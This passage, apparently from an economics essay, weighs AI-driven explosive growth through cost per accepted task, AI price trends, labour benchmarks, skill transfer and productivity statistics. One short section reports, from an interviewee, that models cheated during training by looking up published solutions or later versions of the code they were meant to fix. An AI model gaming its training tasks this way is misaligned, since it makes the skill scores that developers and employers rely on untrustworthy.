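They then assess nine counterarguments and find none of them decisive. They take three most seriously: regulation, inputs that take time to accumulate, and the possibility that automation itself is slow. They give less weight to the argument that people will insist on human-made goods, because they think its proponents don't take seriously an AI that can substitute for people across a wide range of tasks. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. This conflicts with Moll and Imas less than it seems to, because an outcome can be extremely unlikely by 2040 and still have an even chance by the end of the century.

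Erdil and Besiroglu complain that objectors rarely say how much growth limits on energy and materials would allow. The weak-link formula gives a rough answer. If energy and materials have a weight of 10%, the elasticity is 0.5 and their supply never grows, output can rise at most tenfold. If the supply grows by 8% a year, so does the ceiling. An economy can produce more of most of these inputs, unlike human labour, so the limit depends on how quickly it can build more power plants, mines and chip factories. When these inputs do limit output, their prices should rise faster than other prices, and their owners should receive a growing share of income. The rise in memory chip prices that Clark mentioned in Bangkok fits this pattern, although a shortage of one component often ends when new factories open.

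Regulation could also hold growth down, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this would generally take lasting global coordination. If a region with a tenth of world output permitted everything and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 2%, world growth would be below 5% at first. After ten years, the region would produce more than half of world output, and world growth would be above 17%. Partial regulation would therefore be more likely to delay a transition than to prevent one. If places or industries with the same AI systems but different rules differed greatly in output or prices, that would suggest the rules were holding growth down.

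### Adoption and demand in Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's three scenarios for the US economy in 2030 show how much GDP depends on AI adoption. At 2025 prices, GDP is $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. These figures are 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% higher than GDP would be without AI.

Korinek and colleagues, who include Charles Jones, use an elasticity of 0.5 and let AI affect only cognitive work. There are no advanced robots. To a first approximation, AI raises TFP by

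labour share × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × gain on each task

In the substantial scenario, the gain in TFP is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.45 is in logarithms and is equivalent to a fall in costs of about 36%. GDP rises by more than TFP because automation also attracts capital. If firms used the same AI for all the work it could affect, the gain in TFP would be about 8%.

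The extreme scenario requires AI to be more productive than people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks, do nearly all of them autonomously and create essentially no new ones for people. By 2030 it does almost half of today's cognitive work. Anthropic thinks this would probably take self-improving AI and fast adoption. Faster research contributes almost nothing by then, since the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher than without AI. The 15% growth comes from moving a large amount of work to machines within a few years, which is the kind of surge the weak-link arithmetic allows.

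Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest one understated what the data already show, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, although other shocks might hide the early signs. That may be optimistic, since the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

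Firms may have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. Lashkari, Li and colleagues point out in *AI and Scale* (2026) that automating a task often has a fixed cost, such as training or fine-tuning a model for it. A $100,000 adaptation costs ten cents per use for a firm that performs the task a million times and $100 per use for one that performs it a thousand times. General-purpose models reduce this problem to the extent that they work without adaptation.

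*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI tends to do consecutive steps, and that jobs use it less when the suitable steps are scattered. Its model also implies that productivity can jump as AI improves, so a long period of slow adoption might end abruptly when AI can do the steps between those it already does. Slow adoption is the binding limit if AI does a task well and costs far less than a worker, yet most firms still have people do it. The lag should be longest in small firms and in tasks they rarely perform.

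One objection is that displaced workers cannot buy what the machines produce. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) criticises the scenarios for calculating GDP only from the supply side. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot show how disruption might reduce demand and so cause further job losses. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which would have the opposite effect.

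In the extreme scenario in Anthropic's figures, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so workers together earn about $20 trillion, almost exactly as much as they would have earned without AI. Practically all of the extra $11 trillion in income from AI goes to the owners of capital. If they spend it or invest it in more machines, demand keeps up with supply. If they try to save it and firms see no reason to invest, output falls short of what the economy could produce. Weak demand would leave machines and data centres idle and push prices and interest rates down, whereas a shortage of energy, chips or skilled people would raise the price of whatever was scarce.

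## Comparing the cost of machine labour with a wage

Copyable labour can replace people on a large scale only if it costs less than they do. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 figure covers the hardware and power needed to do one person's work, but a firm using AI also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results. The right figure to compare with a wage is the cost per accepted task, which is all spending on machine work and its checking divided by the number of usable results.

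### The calculation

1. Choose a task that employers already pay people to do.
2. Set the quality at which the buyer will accept the result, before looking at what the machine produces.
3. Add up what an attempt costs, including model use, a person's time to check the result and any repairs.
4. Divide by the share of attempts that end in an accepted result.
5. Compare the answer with what the task costs by hand, using the worker's full hourly cost. This includes benefits, payroll taxes and paid leave as well as the wage.

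Suppose a two-hour task costs $120 when a person does it. An AI agent can attempt it for $4, a 15-minute human check of the result costs $15, and half the results pass. Each accepted task then costs (4 + 15)/0.5 = $38, less than a third of the human price. Even if computing were free, it would still cost $30, because someone has to check two results on average for every one that passes.

| Change to the example | Cost per accepted task |
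|---|---|
| No change | $38.00 |
| Model use costs a thirteenth as much | $30.60 |
| Computing is free | $30.00 |
| 90% of runs pass | $21.10 |
| The check takes 5 minutes | $18.00 |
| 90% pass and the check takes 5 minutes | $10.00 |

Model use is only about a fifth of the spending here, so making computing cheaper helps less than making the agent more reliable or its work easier to check.

Dividing by the acceptance rate assumes that a failed task has the same chance of success on the next try. If the agent always fails at the same tasks, a person has to do those, and the average cost rises to 4 + 15 + 0.5 × 120 = $79. Either way, the agent saves money if more than 19/120 (about 16%) of its attempts pass.

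Checking also misses some faults. If one accepted result in 50 has a hidden fault that costs $2,000 to fix, that adds $40 per accepted task and more than doubles the cost. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison should include only the machine's extra mistakes. If a manager would also spend 15 minutes checking the human's work, the human price including that time is $135.

The machine's hourly rate is the cost of the task divided by the human hours it replaces. In the example, $38 for two hours of work is $19 an hour, against $60 for the worker. Dividing by the machine's own running time would be wrong, because it exaggerates the cost of running the machine faster. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 can run 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. The faster setting doubles the cost of a task but makes an hour of machine time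 five times as expensive.

### How fast AI prices are falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, with falls of 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), finds that electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper this quickly.

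The cost of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition brings the price down. Extrapolating from a capability's first few months would therefore exaggerate how far its cost will fall.

Other measures give slower rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. It also cites work on the "cost of pass", which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. This is the same as the cost per accepted task, excluding the cost of checking. On two mathematics benchmarks, the cost of pass fell about 25-fold and 3-fold a year.

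In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 list prices and found a much smaller fall. Developers charge by the token, a small unit of text. After adjustment for quality, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of about 10% to 59%. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The list prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead sell a better one at a similar price.

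These results conflict less than they seem to. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, while Zhu averages over the whole market and measures the price of tokens rather than of finished answers. A model with cheaper tokens may not produce cheaper answers if it needs ten times as many tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a fall, but the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu says these data cannot test Epoch's finding.

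For a comparison with wages, the price of the cheapest adequate model matters most, because an employer whose quality standard stays fixed can switch to that model. Epoch's rate is therefore more relevant for tasks that AI can already do. New tasks may need the best available model, whose price can stay high or rise even as the price of last year's performance falls sharply. Epoch AI has pointed out that the training that lets models do harder tasks works largely by helping them make good use of longer outputs, and *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the progress on benchmarks came from more expensive models. Buyers already choose between cheaper and more capable models, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks cannot justify paying for Fable 5.2.

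Even at Epoch's rate, a year of falling prices cuts the $38 in the example by only a fifth, and further years cut it by almost nothing. Most of the remaining saving would have to come from raising the acceptance rate and lowering the cost of the check.

### Work that is cheap to check

The largest savings on record come from tasks with a known answer or an automatic test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains the 50 physics problems that Clark mentioned in Bangkok. A world expert without AI could solve a typical one in about a day or less, and an eight-hour day at $60 an hour would cost $480. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of $2.33 a problem.

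The table compares four of the five agents tested, all with web access. The last column adds $15 for checking each attempt, as in the earlier example.

| Model | Solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer | With a $15 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | $2.33 | $2.37 | $17.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | $4.81 | $5.23 | $21.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | $1.90 | $2.79 | $24.85 |
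| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | $0.75 | $1.39 | $29.16 |

DeepSeek's model is the cheapest source of correct answers if checking is free and the most expensive once somebody has to check.

For a physics calculation, $15 is probably too little to cover checking. Without an answer key, the surest check is to repeat the work, which could cost the whole $480. Chandra and colleagues had to go back to the experts before they could tell that several of Astra's answers were correct, even though they had asked for problems whose answers are easy to verify. In ordinary research, they note, a concrete calculation comes late, and the $2.33 does not cover the earlier work of choosing a theory and a question worth asking.

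Proofs written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, come closest to work that can be checked for free, but their published costs are hard to compare. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, notes that some developers report the cost of a whole campaign, some the cost per problem solved and some the cost per problem tried. An average can also hide how uneven the costs are. On a benchmark of 672 problems from the Putnam competition, the paper's own system cost an average of $20.99 per problem, counting every run. More than half of the total went on just two problems, which took eight runs each and together cost $7,938.75. If costs in the wider economy are similarly uneven, the average cost of a machine's output will look low for a long time while the last few tasks stay expensive.

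Software can also have good automatic tests, and one of the largest savings in 2026 depended on them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to move Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to *The Rustification of Bun* (2026), the job took 11 days and produced more than a million lines of new code. The same source quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year to do it by hand. Willison (2026) gives the estimated AI bill as $165,000. A team of four engineers, at an assumed $250,000 each per year, would have cost $1 million, about six times as much.

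That comparison leaves out several costs. The bill does not include the time Sumner and his colleagues spent, and Willison's token counts cover only the work done before the new code replaced the old. Bun also already had a test suite with a million assertions that did not depend on the programming language, which let the team check a change far too large for anyone to read. A company without such a suite would have to write one first. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells Claude, so his team did not have to pay the bill. The new code does work, though. Anthropic's coding tool had been running on it for nearly a month when Willison wrote, and hardly any users had noticed the change.

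The project may not have replaced a wage either. Sumner's estimate included a year without bug fixes or new features, which few software companies would accept, so the rewrite might never have happened without AI. When machines do work that nobody would have paid people to do, they still add to output, but this does not show that employers are replacing workers with machines.

The bill also shows why the price per token is a poor guide to cost. Willison's token counts imply an average of about $2.10 per million tokens, because more than nine-tenths of the input was cached text, which is cheaper to process again. Fable 5.2, a later model in the same series, has list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

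### Benchmarks built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to the procedure above, because it uses real freelance projects and measures the results against what a client would accept. It consists of 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The news site The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the headline measure is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

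*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored the 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

An agent with an acceptance rate of 16.1% may already be worth paying for. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer if it fails, so that people still do most of the work. The client saves money if running the agent and checking its work cost less than the acceptance rate times the price of the project. For a $600 project, that limit was $15 in October 2025 and about $97 in July 2026. At about $24 an hour, the rate implied by the freelancers' projects, $97 buys about four hours of checking for a job that takes a professional about 25 hours. This estimate is rough because it assumes that success is equally likely on cheap and expensive projects and that the client does not mind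 the delay.

Models score much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. In its updated results, the best model matched or beat an industry expert in about 74% of comparisons. OpenAI also found that its models were about 100 times faster and cheaper than the experts, but The Decoder notes that these figures count only the models' running time and usage charges, not review and revision. For the $120 task, a run at a hundredth of the human price would cost $1.20. If checking each result costs $15 and 74% are accepted, the cost per accepted task is about $22, which makes the AI between five and six times cheaper than the expert.

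The most recent GDPval scores are less useful for comparisons with wages. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks models on GDPval tasks by comparing them with one another, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, ten more than the model in third place. These scores can keep rising without showing whether the best model has passed the standard of a paid professional.

Partial credit causes a similar problem. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest leaders, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. An employer with that standard cannot treat an average mark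 of 65% as an acceptance rate of 65%. A failed draft might still save time. In the example, if a person could make it acceptable in 45 minutes, the task would cost $4 + $15 + $45 = $64, about half the human price.

All these benchmarks are probably easier than the jobs they come from. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect AI that improves on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. Somebody first has to turn a vague request into a clear task. If a human worker would have done that as part of the job, the time it takes should be included in the cost of machine labour.

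The comparison also depends on which fields it covers. Kan and colleagues built their benchmark, GDPx, from the fields where they think the best models are most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. This is sensible for tracking the best models, but even if AI cost less than human workers in every GDPx field, that would tell us little about most occupations.

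### List prices, true costs and scarce chips

Buyers can pay far less for AI than the list price. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into a form that computers can check, reports that each problem cost less than $5 on a flat-rate subscription. The same work would have cost about $29 at metered prices. Chandra and colleagues paid $180 to run GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, on a similar plan, compared with about $683 at list price.

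The price of machine labour can also be low because someone other than the employer is covering part of the cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr suggested that part of the fall in AI prices reflects investors covering the developers' losses. A subsidised price saves the employer money, but it cannot support a lasting change in the economy. A better test compares the wage with the full cost of supplying the work, including each copy's share of the training cost.

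Hardware prices can raise or lower the cost of machine labour. Chips have become much cheaper relative to their performance. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful. But Nvidia earns high margins, and Epoch AI wrote in *Our latest work* in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If machines become good at more kinds of paid work, firms will bid more for chips, and the rental price of AI capital can rise even as each chip does more work.

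In the example, chip owners could raise the cost of a run from $4 to $45, more than elevenfold, before an accepted task cost as much as the $120 worker. For a task that needs much more computing, with runs that start at $30, a 50% rise would be enough to match the worker's cost. Changes in the price of computing can therefore make a task cheaper to automate one year and more expensive the next, without any change in what the model can do.

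The wage itself may fall, since employers will not pay people much more than an accepted machine result costs. Comparing machines with the current wage could then make AI look less competitive just as it starts to replace people, so the wage from before AI arrived is a useful second benchmark.

### What reading would count

If the machine cost per accepted task, including checking, stayed below the wage for the same task in most occupations, that would be a sign of a broad transition. To measure this, a statistical office could sample ordinary tasks from each occupation in proportion to its total wages, and let the employers who normally buy the work decide what to accept. The sample would have to include tasks without an answer key and physical tasks, which need a robot and its upkeep as well as a model. The office would also have to repeat the measurement until temporary discounts had ended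 and chip prices had responded to the extra demand.

By that standard, the evidence from late 2026 covers only some kinds of work. Machines cost far less than experts for well-posed physics calculations, and probably did for the Bun rewrite. In the best published result on freelance projects, machines still fail on about five in six, and no comparable figures exist for care work, construction or most other in-person jobs. If the gap is closing, the acceptance rate on ordinary projects should keep rising and the human time needed to check each result should fall. Cheaper tokens without either change would make little difference to what employers pay for finished work.

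## Measuring how quickly skills pass to machines and their copies

A low cost per accepted task only helps in work that machines can already do. How far copyable labour spreads beyond that work depends on how quickly machines learn new occupations and how quickly those skills pass from one machine to others. Skills transfer by four routes, and each needs its own measure.

| Route | What to measure |
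|---|---|
| From people to a machine | Cost and months needed to bring a machine up to an employer's standard in a new occupation |
| From a machine to its copies | Cost of running one more instance at the same quality |
| From a model to its successors | Months from the first success to success by a model that is cheap or free to download |
| From machines to people | How much better novices work with AI, and how much of the gain they keep without it |

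No statistical office publishes a series on any of these. The closest thing to such a series is Epoch AI's repeated measurement of how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones.

### What copying does to the cost of a skill

Suppose teaching a machine a skill costs $10 million and running it costs $1 an hour. Over 100,000 hours of work, the average cost is $101 an hour, nearly all of it for teaching. Over 100 million hours, it is $1.10.

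If training a person costs $200,000 and a career lasts 60,000 hours, training adds about $3.33 to the cost of each hour of work, however large the profession becomes.

| Total hours worked | Teaching cost per machine hour | Training cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100.00 | $3.33 |
| 1 million | $10.00 | $3.33 |
| 10 million | $1.00 | $3.33 |
| 100 million | $0.10 | $3.33 |

If the machine replaces a worker who costs $60 an hour, it pays for itself after about 170,000 hours, or 85 years of full-time work. If the skill goes out of date after two years, teaching it to the machine is worth the money only where at least 43 people would otherwise do the job. Cutting the teaching cost to $1 million lowers that number to about five. Cheaper teaching therefore matters most for small occupations, while in large ones the running cost soon becomes the larger expense.

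Some costs do not shrink with copying. If each firm has to spend k on adapting the machine and then uses it for h hours, the average cost is

F/H + k/h + c

where F is the teaching cost, H is the total hours across all firms and c is the hourly running cost. With 100 million hours in total, an adaptation cost of $50,000 and 5,000 hours per firm, the average comes to $11.10 an hour, and $10 of that is adaptation. A developer's figures for the cost of one more instance would leave this out.

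### What it costs to teach a machine

Developers now teach many skills by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a simulated workplace, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training reinforces whatever succeeded. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and companies that build these tasks. They report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A replica of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. They also cite an estimate that computing costs about $2,400 per task.

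At those prices, a thousand tasks and ten simple websites would cost between $2.8 million and $4.6 million, including computing. That covers the training materials, but nobody has shown that a thousand tasks are enough to bring a model up to an employer's standard in a new occupation. Some occupations may not be teachable this way yet, because a model can't learn from a task if every attempt fails. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time. If it never succeeds, people first have to supply demonstrations or easier tasks.

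Interviewees found that managing the experts who write the tasks and checking their work were bigger bottlenecks than money, which suggests recording calendar time as well as cost. Total spending is a poor substitute for either measure. According to Barber and Denain, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year, but we can't tell whether each occupation is getting cheaper to cover without knowing how many that money would cover.

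### Whether one occupation helps with the next

Models need less training to take on new occupations if training on one kind of work improves their performance on others. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks, such as work with documents and calendars. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, rose by 5.8 percentage points. The model also ran formal tests on its code in nearly twice as many attempts, which suggests that it had learned to check its work more generally.

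*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports a similar experiment in a simulated customer-support company. Training raised the pass rate on new tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%, and scores on three outside benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. Both studies come from Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits if such training transfers widely. But *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, reports gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside tests of tool use after general agent training.

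Gains in other environments were much smaller when Xi, Guo and colleagues trained two small models on one of five environments at a time, including a web shop, a search task and a household simulation (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026). Across the ten runs, scores rose by an average of 46 points in the training environment and only 3.4 points in the others. Training the larger model on a grid-world game cut its web-shop score from 29% to 10%. Training on several environments worked better, and models that learned them one after another forgot little.

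Larger models and more varied training may explain why the other experiments showed more transfer. Even there, a gain of five to ten points is only a head start on a new occupation. It is also hard to predict which occupations will benefit. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, helped more with simulated science experiments than training on a more realistic household simulation did.

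### How long a skill stays exclusive

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index, up from about three months in October 2025. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK government's AI safety institute put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

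These lags measure how long followers took to reach a level the leaders had already passed, so they can understate the distance to the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. An employer whose work needed a model scoring 60 would have had to keep waiting for an open one.

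An open model may also need expensive hardware, so the date when one first succeeds on affordable hardware should be recorded separately. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

Some skills can pass between models without retraining. In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), agents turn records of past attempts into written instructions. Moving these instructions between two models improved results in 11 of 12 cases, by 4.2 points on average. The transfer takes little effort, but it is a small improvement to a model that could already do many of the tasks.

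A lag of four months is short compared with the years it takes to train a professional, and it means that a skill one lab has paid to develop soon becomes available to nearly everyone. The lag measures how quickly skills spread, but it is a poor measure of how quickly machines acquire new ones, because followers can stay four months behind the leader whether it advances quickly or slowly.

### What novices gain

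*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, is the best-known evidence on skills passing from machines to people. A large software company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The company introduced it in stages, so the study could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less experienced and less skilled agents resolved 30% more. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

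Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that when the assistant broke down, agents still worked faster than they had before they first used it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. Some of the skill had therefore passed to the agents. Less skilled agents also began to write more like highly skilled ones. This fits the idea that the machine learns from the best workers and passes their methods on to the rest.

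A randomised trial at Alibaba found smaller effects (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). It followed 5,940 customer-service agents with less than a year in the job, about half of whom received an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9% but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but came back with the same problem just as often. Among agents who had started in the top fifth, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose.

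Part of the difference is that Alibaba's agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Their chats were also short and followed standard procedures, while the software company's were longer and more complex. The 15% gain is therefore a poor guide to other jobs, although weaker workers benefited most in both studies.

Whether people keep a skill depends a good deal on what they ask the machine to do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the trials. In one with about a thousand high-school students, a standard chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. In another trial, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In a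 third, students with an assistant scored higher on an unaided test and kept most of the gain a week later.

Other experiments also had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved fewer reading problems and skipped more of them after losing access to the AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), some of the gain carried over and participants did no worse on average, but the follow-up came immediately after the task. Fan knows of no system that measures these effects across a population. Developers can see millions of conversations but not whether users learn anything, and trials that test learning rarely involve more than about a thousand people.

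### If people stop learning

Machines learn from skilled people, so a fall in human skill could eventually slow the machines too. Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, models this loop. A worker's skill γ is the precision with which she knows the best way to do a job, and the best way keeps changing. From one period to the next, her skill follows

1/γ_next = ρ²/(γ + s) + d

where s is what she learns from the period's work, ρ is how far old knowledge remains relevant and d is new uncertainty. To see the effect of delegating, take ρ² = 0.9 and d = 0.02. If doing the work herself gives s = 5, skill settles at 15.8. If handing it to AI gives only s = 1, skill settles at 9.3.

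In the full model, experienced workers also learn more from each task, which creates a tipping point. Workers who start above it keep practising and become experts, while those who start below it rely on AI and never catch up. Their recorded actions mostly repeat information the AI already had, so they add little to its training data, but no individual worker bears that loss. Making AI twenty times better at processing data would barely change the outcome, because nobody produced the missing information.

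Cai's result holds only if fresh human data is essential for improving AI. Cai accepts that the mechanism is weaker where a machine can check its own results, as in formal mathematics, and expects it to matter most for clinical, legal and strategic judgement. That distinction seems right, and much of Clark's evidence for a singularity comes from tasks where machines can check their own results.

Beginners learn by doing entry-level tasks that machines can now take over. Ide (2025) estimates in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that automating 5% of such tasks would lower long-run US growth per person by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% by about 0.35. In the second case, the lost growth would cancel a one-off productivity gain of 7% within 20 years. These estimates are illustrative and leave out any help that AI gives to innovation.

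Cheaper AI need not reduce learning. In the model in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), it also helps managers create new tasks that beginners can learn from. The same modelled economy can end up with plenty of learning or almost none, and cheaper technology makes the good outcome better and the bad one worse. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) add that people build less skill when AI makes their tasks easier, even as average wages rise.

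These losses of human skill would not rule out explosive growth if machines could do the whole job, because the economy would no longer need those skills. They would matter if people's work still limited output. Falling human skill would be a warning sign for growth if the cost of teaching machines the next occupation also stopped falling.

### How a measured transfer can mislead

A model may know the answers to a test without having the skill. A model that can solve 40% of the problems on its own will score 52% if a fifth of the answers have leaked. Models can also cheat during training. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models searching for published solutions or looking up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. New private tasks reduce the problem of leaked answers, and checking how the model reached its answer helps catch cheating.

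A skill may also fail when moved to a firm with different software and rules. In *RLHarness* (2026), replacing the instructions developed for one task with those from a related task lowered scores by about 4% to 8% for route planning, but by 12% and 22% for two tasks that depended on specific business rules. A fair test would therefore use firms whose systems and documents played no part in training.

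Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people rarely write down, is harder to deal with. Customer support is an unusually easy case because the chats record most of the work. Even there, the assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied sometimes made no suggestion because its training data had too few examples of the problem. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports, from a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, that some now write down what they know so that AI can use it. The time they spend on this is part of the work of teaching the machine.

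### Adding occupations at a falling cost

The clearest sign of a broad transition would be a steady fall in the cost and time of teaching machines a new occupation. Each year, an independent body could draw a few occupations at random from those that machines cannot yet do, then record every expense and the months until the machine met employers' standards in firms that were new to it. The draw should be random because developers start with the work that is easiest to teach. If the cost per occupation fell from $10 million to $1 million, a budget of $1 billion would cover 1,000 occupations instead of 100.

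The sample would have to include physical work, where evidence is thinnest. On Epoch AI's furniture-assembly benchmark, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, but the models were reasoning about photographs rather than assembling furniture. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026), which studies coding agents for physical tasks, has a useful design for testing transfer. It compares agents given lessons from a related task with agents given lessons from an unrelated task and agents given none. If unrelated lessons helped as much as related ones, the agents would have gained something more general than the skill itself.

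The prices that Barber and Denain collected are a starting point for office work, but they come from a single round of interviews, so they cannot show whether the cost of adding an occupation is falling. They also cover only tasks done on a computer, so they cannot show what it would cost to teach a robot to rewire a house.

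## Reading the productivity statistics

If machines take over paid work, output should grow faster than the hours people work. In the three years to early 2026, the US economy grew by about 2.5% a year while employment hardly grew, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026). The early spread of copyable labour would produce roughly this pattern, but so would an ordinary investment boom with cautious hiring.

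### How statisticians compute output per hour and TFP

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates output per hour by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked by everyone in the sector, including the self-employed and unpaid family workers. It counts only human hours, so work done by machines adds to output but not to hours.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that capital and labour don't explain. To calculate it, the Bureau of Labor Statistics weights each group of workers by its share of the wage bill and each kind of capital by its share of capital income. The Bureau's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that output of private nonfarm businesses grew by 2.6% in 2025, capital input by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1%. Combined inputs grew by 1.7%, which implies a weight of a little under 0.4 for capital. TFP grew by the remaining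 0.8% (the figures don't subtract exactly because they are rounded).

Taking the growth of hours away from both sides of the growth-accounting formula splits labour productivity into three parts:

growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + α × (growth of capital − growth of hours) + labour composition

Capital intensity measures the effect of giving each hour of work more equipment and software. Labour composition measures the effect of shifts towards more educated or experienced workers.

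| Contribution, in percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Capital intensity | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Labour composition | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Output per hour (total, rounded) | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The figures for 2025 are preliminary, but they fit poorly with the claim that an AI take-off began that year. TFP growth almost halved, and capital intensity contributed slightly less than in 2024 despite the rush to build data centres.

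### Where copyable labour would appear

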